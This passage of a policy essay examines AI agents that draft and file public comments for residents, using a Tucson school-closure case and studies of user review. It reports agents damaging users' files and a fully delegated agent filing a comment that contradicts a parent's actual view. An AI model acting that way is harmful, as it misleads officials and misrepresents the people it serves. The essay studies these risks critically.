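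Anthropic was arguing for replacing most of these requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and a resident might take more care over a letter with her name on it. But real users make similar mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had switched off the requests. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

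People review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. A citizen whose agent drafts one letter a month about a school would probably review it as carefully as a plan, but with forty letters a month, each would probably get only as much attention as the fiftieth command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experienced users let agents do more without approval but also interrupt them more often, so some people may simply be getting better at choosing what to check.

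An agent could make matters worse by treating every approval as proof that it understood its user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software workers decide what to permit, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines instead of trust. If the renter approves ten letters unread and the agent raises its estimate of *p* each time, it will soon stop asking her. The agent should count only the answers she gave before seeing a draft as evidence.

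People who have an AI write for them may realise too late that the text doesn't represent them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some people had sent personal messages it had drafted and then regretted them. "It wasn't me," one of them wrote. Severe cases of the problems studied occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The paper also describes a hypothetical person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft a public comment and ends up with one that doesn't reflect her position. This kind of mistake may be harder to put right than a regretted private message, because the council may vote before she notices it.

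### Ways to keep the user involved

A short interview on each topic is probably the best use of a user's first five minutes, because the user can correct a wrong position before the agent writes a letter based on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes in multi-step tasks. About 81 percent preferred checking along the way to checking once at the end, and checking along the way reduced task time by about 14 percent. The user still has to read the draft, because the agent can add mistakes after the interview.

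Requiring users to write one sentence in their own words would make it harder for them to approve a comment without thinking. The closest evidence is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), which gave students eight AI suggestions for improving their essays, four of them deliberately flawed. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason.

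| | Accept or reject | Accept or reject, with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons made the students more selective without making them reject good advice, since the small difference on sound suggestions could be due to chance. It also raised the median time from about two minutes to five among students who didn't accept everything. Students who wrote reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, often with reasons as thin as "worth adding". A resident could also give a thin reason, or have a chatbot write her sentence. But an honest sentence about a steep hill would help officials too, which makes this remedy worth the extra minutes. People who find writing difficult should be able to dictate their sentence.

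A monthly limit on filings mainly protects other people. California's SB 1159 protects personal use of AI only at a volume that resembles ordinary participation. A user could set a firmer limit herself, such as four comments a month. She would then have to choose what matters most and would have time to read each draft, but no single comment would be more accurate. The limit could also hurt a tenant who has five urgent problems in one month, so users should be able to override it. Limiting the agent's questions to the user but not its filings would be worse than having neither limit, because the agent would have to guess more often.

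Expiring mandates deal with changes of mind and circumstance, but an expiry date alone isn't enough. The school board in Buffalo, New York, rejected a revised closure plan on 18 November 2026 (Castro de la Mata, *Buffalo school board rejects revised school closure plan in 5-3-1 vote*, 2026). Twelve days later it voted 5 to 4 to close six schools (Castro de la Mata, *'Total disgrace': Buffalo school board approves plan to close six schools*, 2026). A mandate that ran until the end of the year would have covered both votes, although a parent's view of the first plan might not apply to the second. Permission to comment on a proposal would be safer if it also lapsed whenever the proposal changed.

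With all these remedies, the user stays at home. An agent could also invite her to attend a meeting. This takes more of her time than the other remedies, but it lets her hear from neighbours and answer an official's question herself, which the others don't. The agent should send such invitations sparingly, perhaps two or three times a year, when she knows something that officials don't or when the vote looks close. Invitations might also do more than reminders to correct a draft, since only 8 of 91 people on Habermolt ever revised what their agents had posted.

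### One school closure under three settings

One of the schools on Tucson's list is Steele, whose pupils would move to Booth-Fickett from 2028. A teacher told the board that about 40 percent of Steele's pupils come from ten nearby apartment complexes. Jennifer Eckstrom, a board member, complained that nobody from the district had asked Steele parents how pupils who now walk would reach the new school. The superintendent confirmed that the district consultant's job had not included surveying families.

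Suppose a mother in one of those complexes works evenings and has no car. Her son walks to Steele, and he would have to cross a six-lane road to walk to Booth-Fickett. In the spring, she told her agent that the district wastes money on half-empty buildings. The mother, the road and the times in the table are invented, except for the length of the meeting.

| | Flag only | Draft and approve | Full delegation |
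|---|---|---|---|
| Her time | About 5 hours if she attends, 5 minutes if she can't | About 20 minutes | None |
| Accuracy | She speaks for herself | Good, if the agent asks about the journey and she reads the draft | The agent supports the closure because of what she said in the spring |
| What the board learns | The problem with the road, and her answers to its questions | The problem with the road, if members read her comment | That a Steele parent seems to favour closing the school |
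| What she learns | The plan, and what other families and board members think | The plan, and the main arguments on each side | Nothing, unless she checks |

Flagging alone gives the best result if she can swap her shift. At the hearing she might learn from a teacher that about 44 percent of Steele's pupils receive special education services, or from Romero that doing nothing could lead the state to label the district high-risk. But if she can't get the evening off, the board hears nothing from her. For many people with jobs and small children that is more likely, so a rule that limits agents to flagging would mostly help people who are already free to attend.

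Full delegation is worse than silence here, because the board would hear support from a parent who opposes the plan. A better agent might have guessed that she would oppose it and pointed out that proficiency among Steele's youngest pupils had risen from 24 to 53.5 percent in a year. That would have put her on the right side, but Romero had already given the board that figure. The board needed to know how the parent's son gets to school, which the agent could learn only by asking her.

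Drafting with approval takes twenty minutes of her time and gets the road into the record. It would also be worth inviting her to the next meeting, because the outcome is uncertain and a parent who can describe the crossing in person might make a difference. By the end of the hearing, two of the five board members had said they would vote no, Romero had objected to the Collier merger, and the other two hadn't said how they would vote. Three no votes would stop the plan, and the board is due to vote on 8 December.

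### What public bodies must supply

A careful agent is of little use if the school board publishes vague notices and nobody reads the comments. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Weinberg (2026) argues that the technology for large-scale public deliberation already exists, but public institutions lack the staff, purchasing rules, auditing skills and legal frameworks to govern it. Agencies without technical staff write specifications that vendors interpret loosely, and they often waive or make poor use of their right to audit the software.

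Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve rare views as well as human summaries do, and he would bar software that fails. He would also show participants how the software had categorised their comments and let them correct its summary before officials receive it. The mother could then object if the summary mentioned only "transport concerns" and not her road. His proposals would be expensive for a small school district, but a state could test the software once for all its districts.

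Weinberg writes mainly about software that governments use to run and summarise discussions. If residents used their own agents, public bodies would have further work to do, starting with publishing notices that a machine can read reliably. Each notice should state in fixed fields what the proposal is, which places it affects, who decides, when the hearing is, when comments close, and which version of the plan is current.

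Seattle's school superintendent announced in a newsletter on 25 October 2026 that he intended to close schools, but he didn't name them, so no agent could have worked out which families to warn. Washington law requires 90 days between a proposal to close a school and the final vote, with a separate hearing for each school. Cruickshank (2026), in *Issue 53*, a newsletter critical of the closure process, expects a lawsuit over whether the October announcement started the 90-day period. On 18 November the school board also dropped its own additional waiting periods of 30 and 14 days, so an agent that relied on the old policy would have given parents the wrong timetable.

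Board members said the change would let them hear from the public sooner, but Cruickshank thinks it mainly speeds up the closures. At the same meeting, the board let the superintendent close "instructional sites" without a hearing or a board vote. Notices should therefore cover decisions officials make on their own, as well as agenda items.

Agents could submit comments through a separate form, which would help staff deal with the volume. The form would record whether the user approved the text, which part she wrote herself, and which facts she vouches for. It should also separate views she has approved from predictions of what she thinks, and officials should not count the predictions. Low and Duys acknowledge that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them.

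The channel could also carry questions from officials to residents. Tucson's district could have asked the agents of Steele families how their children get to school, and each agent could have passed the question on or given an answer its user had already agreed to share. The district would still have needed paper forms and phone calls to reach everyone else. The main danger is that officials start to ignore comments sent through the agents' channel. In California, at least, a council must treat a letter that a resident has approved like any other letter, so it may sort these comments but not ignore them.

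Finally, public bodies should reserve speaking time for people. At the Tucson hearing, one board member asked to have the written comments read aloud. The board's clerk said this would take about an hour and the board needed time for questions before its sign language interpreters had to stop at 10 p.m. She asked that members receive the comments in writing instead. If 200 agents had each spoken for a minute, they would have taken three hours and twenty minutes, and some parents would have gone home before their turn.

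A board could limit spoken comments to residents who attend or call in, with an exception for disabled people who need software to speak for them. To keep written comments from being overlooked, staff could take five minutes before the debate to report any facts in them that are new to the board. That report should include the mother's six-lane road even if only one comment mentions it.
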